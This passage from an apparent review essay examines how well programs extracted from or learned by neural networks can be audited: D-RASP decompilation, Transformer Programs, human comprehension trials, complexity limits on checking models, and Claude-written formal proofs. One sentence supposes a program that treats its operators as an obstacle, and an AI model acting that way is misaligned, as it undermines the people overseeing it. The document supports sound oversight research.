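Single-token accuracy also overstates how well these programs work. For *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 of them and measured how many whole answers were correct. On ranking symbols by frequency, the best program got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of whole answers. On adding numbers of up to two digits, the figures were 75% and 3%. Later changes to the training data, network size and training length together raised the share of whole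 addition answers that were correct to 76%.

Rounding also reduced accuracy. Partway through one training run, the relaxed network got 90.5% of additions completely right, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2%.

Reading the code helped explain errors. One program counted how often each symbol appeared and answered every sampled test correctly. A solver then found that the program gave the wrong answer for seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that it counted to seven correctly but answered six because it had no label for seven, an answer no training example had needed. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, which answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly.

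The ranking program was harder to repair. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. For second place, most of the program's calculations gave 3 a score of 15.9 and 4 a score of 15.8. One count, which was correct, then took 8.6 off the score for 3 but only 1.4 off the score for 4. That explains this error, but the program has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and the researchers did not work out its whole method. After retraining with more data, a larger network and more ties, the new program's answer was still wrong, at 4, 1, 1.

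### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

Transformer Programs require a special kind of network, so they don't fulfil the original hope of training a network freely and extracting a program afterwards. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They trained small GPT-2-style networks in the standard way and translated them into D-RASP, their version of RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

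A D-RASP program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position's number. It has four main operations:

- "Select" scores pairs of positions, for instance giving a high score if one comes just before the other.
- "Aggregate" turns the scores into weights with a softmax and takes a weighted average of a variable over the positions so far.
- An element-wise operation applies a function to the variables at one position.
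- "Project" turns a variable into a score for each possible next token.

The translation handles the blended numbers by creating a separate variable for every route information could take through the network. One variable might hold the tokens that passed through the second head of the first layer, and another the tokens that then passed through a head in the third layer. Multiplying each variable by the right weights and adding the results gives the network's own numbers. Huang and colleagues prove that, under one condition, this program computes exactly what the network does.

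The translation is exact only if dividing by a fixed amount would work as well as layer normalisation, a step in which a transformer divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 2 for one input and 4 for another, the network halves the numbers in the first case and quarters them in the second. The size of each contribution then depends on all the others, so the routes can't be separated. In practice, the researchers train fixed amounts to replace the standard deviations and check whether the network still gives the same answers.

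The exact program is far too long to read. In a network with four heads per layer, each head adds a new version of every variable that enters the layer, so one variable becomes five. The feed-forward layer then adds a new version of each of those five, making ten. At this rate, the two initial variables become 20,000 after four layers. Each head also needs a line for every pair of variables it might compare. The fourth layer receives 2,000 variables, so its four heads need 4 × 2,000 × 2,000 = 16 million lines.

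Causal pruning makes the program shorter. The method gives each connection in the network a gate. When a gate closes, a constant replaces whatever the connection carried, so nothing about the input gets through. Gradient descent trains all the gates together to minimise

loss = difference from the original network's output + λ × number of open gates

A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the network less closely. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes connections between whole components, then the remaining routes, and finally the pairs of variables that heads compare. It then tries to replace each remaining table of numbers with a named rule, such as "the two tokens are equal".

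The researchers decompiled a one-layer and a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent character in a string. The exact translations were 56 and 16,201,616 lines long, respectively, but both were reduced to the same three-line program. The first line averages the tokens so far, which gives each character's share of the string. The second uses these shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. MIPS had failed on similar tasks because it needed separate states, whereas D-RASP can represent a share directly.

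### A program for copying

Another network learned to copy a list in which no token appears twice. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted from it amounts to this in plain words:

```
previous = the token one position back
next     = the token at the position where "previous" equals the current token
output   = next, or the end marker if there is no next token
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, followed by a separator that tells the network to start copying:

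| Current token | What the program finds | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | The first token, by a special rule | 14 |
| 14 | 23, because 14 comes before it | 23 |
| 23 | 6, because 23 comes before it | 6 |
| 6 | No further token in the list | End marker |

Theorists had already proposed that transformers copy in this way, but here an automatic method recovered it from the weights.

An auditor can also see from the program where copying should fail. In the list 14, 23, 14, 6, both 23 and 6 come after a 14, and the program has no rule for choosing between them. Testing only lists without repeats would not reveal this. The researchers compared the network with the program only on such lists, so their comparison doesn't show whether the network fails in the same way.

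### Which networks yield programs

The researchers trained networks on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. They trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. They kept the best network for each task, along with some weaker ones, and counted decompilation as a success if a pruned program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

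| Tasks | Best network handled longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

Decompilation failed for five of the formal languages on which the networks generalised, in each case because of layer normalisation. On the algorithmic tasks too, the networks that failed on longer inputs could not be decompiled.

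The link between generalising and decompiling looks a little weaker in a further test, with ten networks per task trained from different random starts. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, two networks yielded programs although none of the ten generalised. On a task of copying lists in which only pairs of neighbours are unique, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs.

Part of the link may come from the method, which requires the program to match the network on long inputs even where the network's answers have become erratic. The researchers therefore took six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and mostly useless at the longest lengths, and looked for programs that matched them only up to 50. This yielded programs for three of the six. A network can evidently perform very well in its normal range in a way that the method can't simplify, and an auditor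 would particularly want to understand networks like those.

### What a 90% match leaves out

A program that meets the threshold may give a different answer from the network on up to one input in ten. If the network handled a million requests a day, that would be up to 100,000 differences. These may not be random or harmless, and they might all involve one unusual kind of input, as with the missing tie-break rule.

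The threshold also applies before the last simplifications, which can lower the match. One program for the interleaved votes fell from a 92% match to 80% when named rules replaced its tables, and one for counting fell from 94% to 86%. Others stayed at 99% or 100%.

A program can closely match a network without reproducing all of its mistakes. The three-line program from the one-layer network found the most frequent character almost 100% of the time and agreed with the network 99% of the time. Some of the disagreements must therefore be mistakes that only the network makes. Someone who read the program would correctly conclude that the algorithm works but miss those mistakes.

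Running the program in place of the network would solve this problem, as it does for logic gate networks and Transformer Programs. That makes sense for counting characters, but if the network is more capable than the program, its owner has a reason to keep running the network.

Counting lines also makes the programs look simpler than they are. Named rules replaced only 34% of the select operations in the published programs, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the element-wise ones. The rest are tables or functions that a person has to interpret. The program for brackets nested up to four deep has four lines, but one of them applies a learned function with no formula. Huang and colleagues worked out what it does from its outputs for sample inputs.

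### More than one program can fit

A program extracted from a network may not be the only one that fits it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation fits in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly.

A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is "a or b, but not both", which needs the intermediate results "a or b" and "a and b". Another is "a without b, or b without a", which needs the intermediate results "a without b" and "b without a". To find out which algorithm a network uses, researchers look for neurons that seem to hold one of these results, change their values, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used that algorithm.

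Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and both passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the network. Starting instead from parts of the network, they found many that could compute XOR alone, each with several valid interpretations. So the usual standards for a good explanation, even when fully met, did not identify a single program.

How much this matters depends on whether the auditor wants to predict the network's answers or correct its faults. XOR has only four possible inputs, so any correct program predicts the network's answers equally well. When there are more inputs than anyone can test, programs that match the network on every tested input may still differ on the others. An auditor using one program to correct a fault may also change different neurons than an auditor using another.

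D-RASP's results were fairly stable. The ten networks trained to find the most frequent character had seven different structures after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. For 10 of 21 networks, every sufficiently accurate pruning run led to the same program. This suggests the method is reliable, but a method that always prefers short programs built from the same operations could keep returning the same program even when others also fit.

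Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask instead whether two networks use the same algorithm, without trying to identify the algorithm. Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task. It then checks whether a network's internal activity is more similar to that of its own variants than to that of the other network. A score near 1 means the method can't distinguish the two networks, and a score near 0 means it nearly always can.

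They tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01, although all the networks gave nearly the same answers. A network's internal workings can therefore reflect which algorithm it uses.

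The method could also save work. On a task about identifying who receives something in a sentence, comparisons between models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, while comparisons across the two families averaged 0.13. Sun and Toneva suggest that someone could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to one many times larger. But the method compares networks, so it can't choose between two programs that fit the same network, as in the XOR case.

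### Would more intelligent networks be easier to extract?

Max Tegmark, a co-author of the MIPS paper, has conjectured that the share of a system's knowledge that people can extract grows with its intelligence. The D-RASP results fit this idea on a small scale. Short programs could be extracted from most of the networks that had learned a method that works at any input length, but from few of those that failed on longer inputs. If more intelligent systems rely more on general methods, extraction should get easier as intelligence grows.

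However, all of those networks were small, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model can be reduced to a short program, because its training data cover many different things, including grammar and facts about the world. Unlike correct sums, the names of the world's rivers can't be generated by a short rule, so a program would have to list them.

Both views could be right. Suppose one model has 100 units of knowledge, and we can turn 10% of them into readable code. A more intelligent model has 10,000 units, and we can turn 50% of them into readable code. The readable share is higher in the second model, as Tegmark expects, but the unreadable part is also larger, at 5,000 units instead of 90. Nobody has yet measured this share for a language model or settled how to count it.

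Extracting one procedure at a time may be more realistic. Researchers have found that some attention heads in real language models work like the copying program, finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating what came next. Huang and colleagues think language models may contain other short programs for particular tasks, but they have not tried to extract any. An auditor who had such a program would also need to know when the model uses it.

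## Do people still understand learned programs as these grow?

A program, whether learned directly or extracted from a network, helps an auditor only if the auditor can understand it. In 1988 Donald Michie, an early machine learning researcher, proposed a way to test this. He called a learning system "strong" if it expresses what it has learned in symbols, and "ultra-strong" if people who study those symbols then do the task better than people who study only the data. Any system that outputs rules or code meets the first standard, but few researchers have tested whether systems meet the second. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, experiments can use Michie's second standard to measure the quality of an explanation.

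### Working through a model by hand

The largest experiment used an easier task than Michie's. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people recruited online to work out a model's yes-or-no answer themselves. Each person received a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a very small neural network. For the last two, they followed a worksheet to do the arithmetic. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer without a worksheet. The table covers the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best.

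| Model | Original input right | Changed input right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The 54% for the neural network was no better than guessing once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests they ran.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed to reach each answer. In one example tree, a decision five levels down took 17 operations and a decision ten levels down took 32. People needed more time as the count rose, and a few of the neural networks took them over 30 minutes. Only the trees showed a clear fall in accuracy, although the paper's abstract describes the fall as general. Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the neural networks were that large, so the difficulty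 may come from the kind of model rather than its size. They also cite six earlier experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 150 people in each, in which more complex rule sets slowed people down without significantly reducing their accuracy.

An auditor can use a computer for this arithmetic. The question about the changed input is closer to an auditor's work, because answering it requires predicting the model's behavior without running it again.

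### Rules that people could use but not find

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports the first experiment that met Michie's higher standard. The researchers disguised the rules for "grandparent" as chemistry, with meaningless names for the substances. The participants were 43 students who knew the logic language Prolog.

Half of the students first tried to find the rule from the examples. Only one of these 22 succeeded, and the others averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. The researchers then showed them the four rules that Metagol had learned, and their average rose to 5.24. Students who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different.

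This large gain shows that people can use a rule they could not have found on their own. But the program had only four rules, and every reader had studied the language it was written in.

### When an explanation does harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tried rules of different lengths. They invented the Island Game, in which a player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. It is noughts and crosses in disguise, so that people could not rely on what they already knew. A learning system produced three strategies, which amount to this:

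- To win in one move, make a move that wins.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and your opponent none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you one pair, so that your opponent has to block it and leaves you a position where the second strategy works.

The main analysis covered 58 people with middling scores on a first test. Half of them practised with the correct answers only, and half also saw explanations based on the rules. The explanations made no difference to one-move wins, helped with two-move wins (p = 0.028) and made people worse at three-move wins (p = 0.005).

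Ai and colleagues account for this with a "cognitive window", which sets two conditions for a useful explanation. The first is that the program must be short enough to learn. They picture a reader as searching through all the programs that could be written with the same parts, and they expect harm if there are more of these than the reader can handle. For programs of n rules, the number is

m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

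where m is the number of rule templates, p the number of predicates and j the most conditions a rule can have. The Island Game has m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number by 4 × 2³ = 32. Judging from how participants described their strategies, the researchers put the limit at two rules for people recruited online and four for students. That gives about a thousand programs for the first group and a million for the second. The three-move strategy takes seven rules when written out in full, which gives 34 billion.

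The second condition is that using the program must save effort, which the researchers measure by counting the symbols a person has to keep in mind. A board counts as 10, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine cells. Considering a single move takes 34 symbols: 12 to pose the question, 21 to hold the old and new boards together, and 1 for the verdict. An explanation helps only if it requires fewer symbols than solving the problem from the bare rules of the game. The one-move strategy fails this condition because it is what a beginner would do anyway. The two-move strategy meets it because counting pairs on one board replaces thinking through the opponent's replies.

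The window fits these results, but the researchers estimated its limits from the same experiment. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect. A separate Island Game trial with students showed no significant effect either, though its analysis included only nine people. The participants also had less than an hour, whereas an auditor can take notes and come back the next day. The limits of two and four rules are therefore better read as what people absorb in a first sitting than as the most they could ever understand.

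If long programs overwhelm people, teaching the parts first might help. Ai, Langer and colleagues tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. People compared fruit on a balance, and some learned to merge before learning to sort, while others learned to sort first. Among the 79 people analysed, those who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001).

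Explanations based on learned rules made no significant difference to either skill. Ai and colleagues interpret the lack of effect on merging as support for the window, because their merging rules offered no shortcut. But with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Why short programs can be hard too

In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students four programs about family relations and asked seven questions about each. They took their measure, how accurately people apply a program to new cases after studying it briefly, from an earlier paper by Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* The target relation was always called "p", and some versions also contained an invented predicate, "p1", which meant "parent". The students had to say what the program as a whole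 defined.

| Relation | Rules without p1 | Rules with p1 | Students who named it correctly | Their score | Score of those who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Across all the students, the average score was 4.2 on "ancestor" and 6.2 on "great-grandparent". "Ancestor" is recursive, but it has at most half as many rules as the long version of "great-grandparent", which was the longest program. Everyone did "ancestor" last, so tiredness may account for some of the difference.

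The wrong names are more worrying for an audit than the low scores, because most students who misunderstood "ancestor" still offered an answer. Thirty-nine gave a wrong name, often one that was too general, such as "related", and only seven gave none or said they didn't know. On the other three programs, students who gave a wrong name tended to take longer to choose it, which could have served as a warning, but on "ancestor" they did not.

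Finding the right name may not have caused the better scores, because students who understood a program would also find it easier to name. Telling students to think of a name before they answered the questions did not help, but students understood the programs better when the programs used the familiar names "father" and "mother" instead of "q1" and "q2". Learned programs usually come with uninformative names, like pred1 and pred2 in ∂ILP's Fizz program.

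Rules also become harder to read when they depend on one another. In a list of the form "if A, then ...; otherwise, if B, then ...", the tenth rule applies only when the conditions of the first nine are not met, so a reader has to check those nine to know when it applies. Muggleton and colleagues describe a study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) that compared such lists with sets of independent rules. People described a class three times as accurately from the independent rules as from the lists.

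Constants are hard to understand for a different reason. The retreat distance of 2.8 map units in the StarCraft program, for example, reflects something about speeds and weapon ranges that nobody wrote down. We can learn little about this problem from these experiments, because the logic programs contained hardly any constants, and the inputs to Slack and colleagues' models had no meaning. Those models contained many constants, but participants could only calculate with them, not judge whether they were sensible.

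### Do shared functions and better names help?

DreamCoder shortens its programs by moving repeated code into a library of reusable functions. The closest thing to a test of whether this helps human readers comes from the family programs, where the invented predicate p1 serves the same purpose. p1 did not help in general. The best sign of a benefit came from "great-grandparent", which p1 shortens from eight rules to three. Students scored about 1.6 points higher on it with p1, but only if they were given meaningless names and had not yet tried to name the program, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

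Compression can also make programs harder to follow. DreamCoder's sorting function calls a function that finds the nth largest element, and that function relies on others. The top line is short, but a reader who wants to know exactly what it does has to read these functions' definitions too. Descriptive names would let the reader look up fewer definitions.

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) also builds a library by compression, but it uses a language model to write a name and a short description for each new function, based on the function and examples of its use. The descriptions help the language model use the functions in later programs, and LILO solved more tasks than DreamCoder. The main experiments measured solved tasks, so they show that the names are useful to a language model but don't show whether people understand the library better.

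A nearly correct name could even make things worse. For example, a learned function might start with 0, go through a list and replace the number it holds whenever it meets a larger one. It returns the largest element of most lists, so a language model might well call it "largest", but for the list −3, −5 it returns 0. A reader who came across "fn_12" would have to look at the definition and might notice the problem, but would probably not check a function called "largest".

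### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier trials, researchers wrote the explanations from hand-made templates, which takes expert effort for every new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models write them instead. The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven yields only 0.54 bits on average. An ILP system learned programs for choosing the best test. Two language models trained on code described the programs, another turned the descriptions into an explanation, and three models graded the results.

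The graders preferred the language models' explanations to the hand-made templates from the earlier trials, but people did not benefit from them. Of the 144 participants analysed, 40 learned without explanations, 62 received the language models' explanations and 42 received short ones written by experts. All then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

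In an exploratory analysis, Ai and colleagues found that the experts' explanations did help the 56 participants who had done best on the first question. On circuits, they beat their counterparts without explanations by about one standard deviation, while the language models' explanations again made no difference. The researchers suggest that the experts' explanations worked because they were brief and kept to the main decision rule. The analysis needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

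The grading also had a more basic flaw, in that some wrong explanations scored highly. The researchers checked the top quarter of explanations by hand and found that several for the second of the three lessons were wrong because they ignored the circuit's structure. People in the trial saw only explanations that had passed the hand check. The language models involved, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best. Newer models may write better explanations, but a high grade from another model would not establish that they do.

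People's impressions of a rule are also an unreliable guide to whether they understand it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes comprehensibility, whether someone can apply a rule correctly, from plausibility, whether they find it convincing. About 3,000 plausibility judgments from 390 people showed no sign of a preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas people preferred longer ones. An extra condition can therefore make a rule more convincing while giving readers one more thing to misapply.

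The clearest benefit from machine-learned rules is still the 2018 result with four rules. The 2022 and 2025 trials, by overlapping teams, found no overall benefit from explanations, but they taught different tasks, so they were not direct replications.

### A million lines

None of these experiments used a program longer than about a page, but we can estimate the reading time for larger ones. An auditor who reads 200 lines an hour, within the range software teams often recommend for careful review, and works 1,800 hours a year would read 360,000 lines a year.

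| Length of program | Time to read it once |
|---|---|
| 100 lines | 30 minutes |
| 10,000 lines | 50 hours |
| 1,000,000 lines | 5,000 hours, or 2.8 years |

The rate of 200 lines an hour assumes code that people wrote for others to read. At that rate, the 2,000-line program for ranking symbols would take ten hours to read, but the researchers who studied it did not work out its whole method. The program that Schema wrote for MazeBench is about as long, and the language model could revise it while someone was still reading it.

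Size is a particular problem for a program that models the world, because neither compression nor a better language can remove facts that have to be listed one by one, like the names of rivers. Even if every line were clear, the whole program would be too long for anyone to read. Reading every line would not be enough either, because the program's behaviour depends on how its rules combine. A program with 10,000 rules has about 50 million pairs of rules. Checking them all at ten seconds a pair would take one person 77 working years, and would still miss some faults that appear only when three rules interact.

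The usual reply is that nobody reads a whole large program. Engineers divide it into modules, each with a limited job and a fixed way of exchanging information with the rest, and an auditor reads the ones that matter. If a million-line program sets drug doses in a 500-line module, an auditor can read that module in two and a half hours. The merge-sort trial offers some support, since people did better with the whole program after learning part of it.

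This works only if the module is separate. If it calls 20 others of the same length, the audit takes more than 50 hours instead of two and a half. If any other part of the program can change its inputs, the auditor may have to read the whole program. Human programmers keep modules separate because they have to maintain the code. A learning system is under no such pressure unless its language or training creates it. A reward for short programs partly works against separation, because it favours functions that many parts of the program share. An auditor can check each shared function once, but a mistake in one affects every part that uses it.

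The auditor also has to know which modules matter for a given question. That is easy when the question is about drug doses, but much harder when it is "does any part of this program treat its operators as an obstacle?" The answer could depend on a module with an innocent name, or on how two modules that are harmless on their own work together.

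## Are programs easier than weights to check by proof?

An auditor who can't read a million lines of code can use a computer to prove something about them. A proof covers every input, including those nobody would think to test, and the auditor only has to understand the statement it proves. Programs might be easier to check this way than weights, but there are mathematical limits on what any checker can prove about either.

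### How hard a question can be

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the evidence takes far longer. "Does this circuit ever output 1?" is in NP because, given an input that produces a 1, a computer can confirm the "yes" by running the circuit on it.

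Problems in coNP have easily checked evidence for their "no" answers. Most safety properties have this form. One counterexample refutes "the car never accelerates at a red light", but if the statement is true, there may be no short proof of it.

The hardest problems in NP are NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would yield one for all of them. The results below assume, as nearly all researchers do, that no such algorithm exists.

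Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared kinds of model by how hard it is to answer questions about a single decision. Their models take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer. They asked three main questions:

- **Smallest change:** How few features would have to change to reverse the decision?
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** What is the smallest set of the input's features that guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are?
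- **Counting completions:** If some features are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a "yes"?

Here is a decision tree for loans with three nodes:

```
income?
    yes:  debt?        yes: reject     no: approve
    no:   guarantor?   yes: approve    no: reject
```

The tree rejects an applicant who has an income, a debt and no guarantor. A computer can find the smallest change that would get the applicant approved by working up from the bottom of the tree and recording the fewest changes needed to reach approval from each node.

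- At "debt", the applicant's own branch leads to rejection and the other branch to approval, so the number is 1.
- At "guarantor", it is also 1, for the same reason.
- At "income", keeping the income costs 0 plus the 1 from "debt". Changing it costs 1 plus the 1 from "guarantor". The smaller total is 1.

The applicant therefore needs to make only one change, paying off the debt. The computer does one small calculation per node, so a tree with a million nodes needs only a million calculations. This works because no path tests the same feature twice. If one did, the computer might change a feature at one node and rely on its old value at another.

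Finding the smallest sufficient reason takes more thought. Having an income and a debt guarantees rejection, as the path through the tree shows. Having a debt and no guarantor also guarantees it, but no path tests those two features together. For the counting question, one of the four combinations of income and debt leads to approval when an applicant has no guarantor.

The table shows how hard each question is in general. Barceló and colleagues' decision diagrams are like decision trees except that branches can merge. The last row is a simpler version of the second question, in which the computer only has to check a proposed reason.

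| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Checking a given reason | P | P | coNP-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a machine that could solve NP problems instantly. Researchers believe the counting versions of NP problems, which make up #P, are harder still.

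Every question is easier to answer for decision diagrams than for networks, which supports the common view that trees are more interpretable. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree, and counting is as hard for a weighted sum as for a network. Barceló and colleagues also caution that they measure computational work, which may not match how well a person understands the model.

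### Questions about the whole model

An auditor usually wants to know about all of a model's decisions, such as whether any of them depends on gender. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied questions of this kind in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. Checking that a model never uses a particular feature is in P for decision diagrams, but coNP-complete for linear models and neural networks.

The result for linear models is surprising, because anyone can see the weight on gender. Suppose a model approves a loan when a score reaches 17. Three features add 6, 10 and 14 points, and being male adds 1. Gender makes a difference only if the other features can total exactly 16, as 6 and 10 do. If the threshold were 16, gender would never matter despite its weight, because the other features cannot total 15. With 60 other features, there are over 10^18 combinations to consider. Faster methods exist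 when the weights are small whole numbers, but not in general.

A question about the whole model can also be easier than one about a single decision. For decision diagrams, finding the smallest set of features that determines every decision takes polynomial time, but finding the smallest set that determines one decision is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the number of minimal sets. A single decision can have exponentially many, but the whole model has only one, which a computer can find by trying to remove each feature in turn.

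### Combining readable parts

Many learned systems combine several simple models by a vote, as GLIDR does with its eight weighted rules per relation. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking a given reason is in P for a single decision tree or linear model, but coNP-complete for a vote among many of them, the same as for a neural network.

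The check stays hard even if every tree or linear model is below a fixed size, because each can express one small condition and the vote can combine these into an arbitrarily difficult logic problem. Two linear models are enough to make the check hard.

Using fewer trees helps. Every input ends in one leaf of each tree, so a computer can check the possible combinations of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have 100³, or a million, combinations, which is manageable, but twenty such trees have 10^40. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who want explanations to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. A person might well prefer to read the shallow ones, so a model that suits a human reader can be harder for a computer to check.

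### Expressive power matters more than notation

These results don't separate explicit programs from implicit ones. Barceló and colleagues prove that a computer can turn any Boolean circuit into an equivalent neural network in polynomial time. The building block is the function relu, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0:

- NOT x = relu(1 − x)
- x AND y = relu(x + y − 1)

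The second formula gives 1 when x = y = 1 and 0 for any other pair of bits. A neural network can also be converted into a circuit, since computers already do its arithmetic with logic gates. A method that could quickly check every circuit could therefore quickly check every network, and vice versa. In the worst case, a logic gate network is as hard to check as a network of weights, even though every gate is visible.

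Decision trees are easier to check because they can't express as much in a given space. To tell whether the number of 1s among 20 bits is odd, a circuit needs 19 XOR gates, but a decision tree has to test every bit on every path, so it has 2^20 (1,048,576) leaves. Someone could turn any circuit into a tree to check it, but the tree would often be too large to store.

Languages such as Python are more expressive than circuits because their programs can loop without a fixed limit, which also makes them even harder to check. If a checker could determine whether any given program ever prints "launch", it could also determine whether any given program finishes. For any program A, we could write a program B that runs A with its printing switched off and then prints "launch", so B prints "launch" exactly when A finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the problem of determining whether a program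 finishes is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every program, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

A neural network with a fixed number of layers and a finite set of inputs always finishes, so someone with unlimited time could check it by trying every input. A general program may never finish, so in the worst case it is harder to check than weights. Weights lose this advantage when a language model works in a loop, writing notes and calling tools, because the whole system is then a general program.

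Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, or a checker that sometimes returns "unknown". It also doesn't apply to languages in which every program stops, such as those of DiPRL, whose control programs have no loops, and ∂ILP, which runs its rules for a fixed number of steps. It does apply to the Python programs that language models write, which are the most capable kind covered so far.

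### Why real programs are often easier

Worst cases are rarely typical, because programmers usually have a reason to think their code works, and a proof can follow that reason. This loop copies n items into a buffer with n cells, numbered from 0 to n − 1:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    buffer[i] = input[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The loop never writes outside the buffer, because i starts at 0 and only increases, so it is never negative, and the loop writes only when i is less than n. Every write therefore lands in one of the n cells. This proof covers every n, while a test covers only one. A trained network has few properties like these that a proof could use, because its weights are just numbers that happened to reduce an error.

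Programmers can also make proofs easier by planning for them. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives the example of insertion sort, where the proof can be easy or difficult depending on the direction in which the code processes the list. Code written without a proof in mind may be correct but still very hard to verify. A learning system would therefore have to look for programs that are both accurate and easy to verify. None of the gradient-based learners described so far has such an objective.

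### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The best evidence on ordinary code comes from a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed software large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a statement about all inputs and wrote a proof of it, which the program Rocq then checked.

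According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs from 123 libraries and took a few weeks. Each proof shows that its program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, a landmark in the field, took 20 person-years.

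These proofs total about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. At the 360,000 lines a year assumed earlier for careful reading, one person would need 500 years to read all 180 million.

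Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small. If a language model keeps rewriting a program, and every new version must come with a proof of the same property, the auditor can rely on that property without trusting the model.

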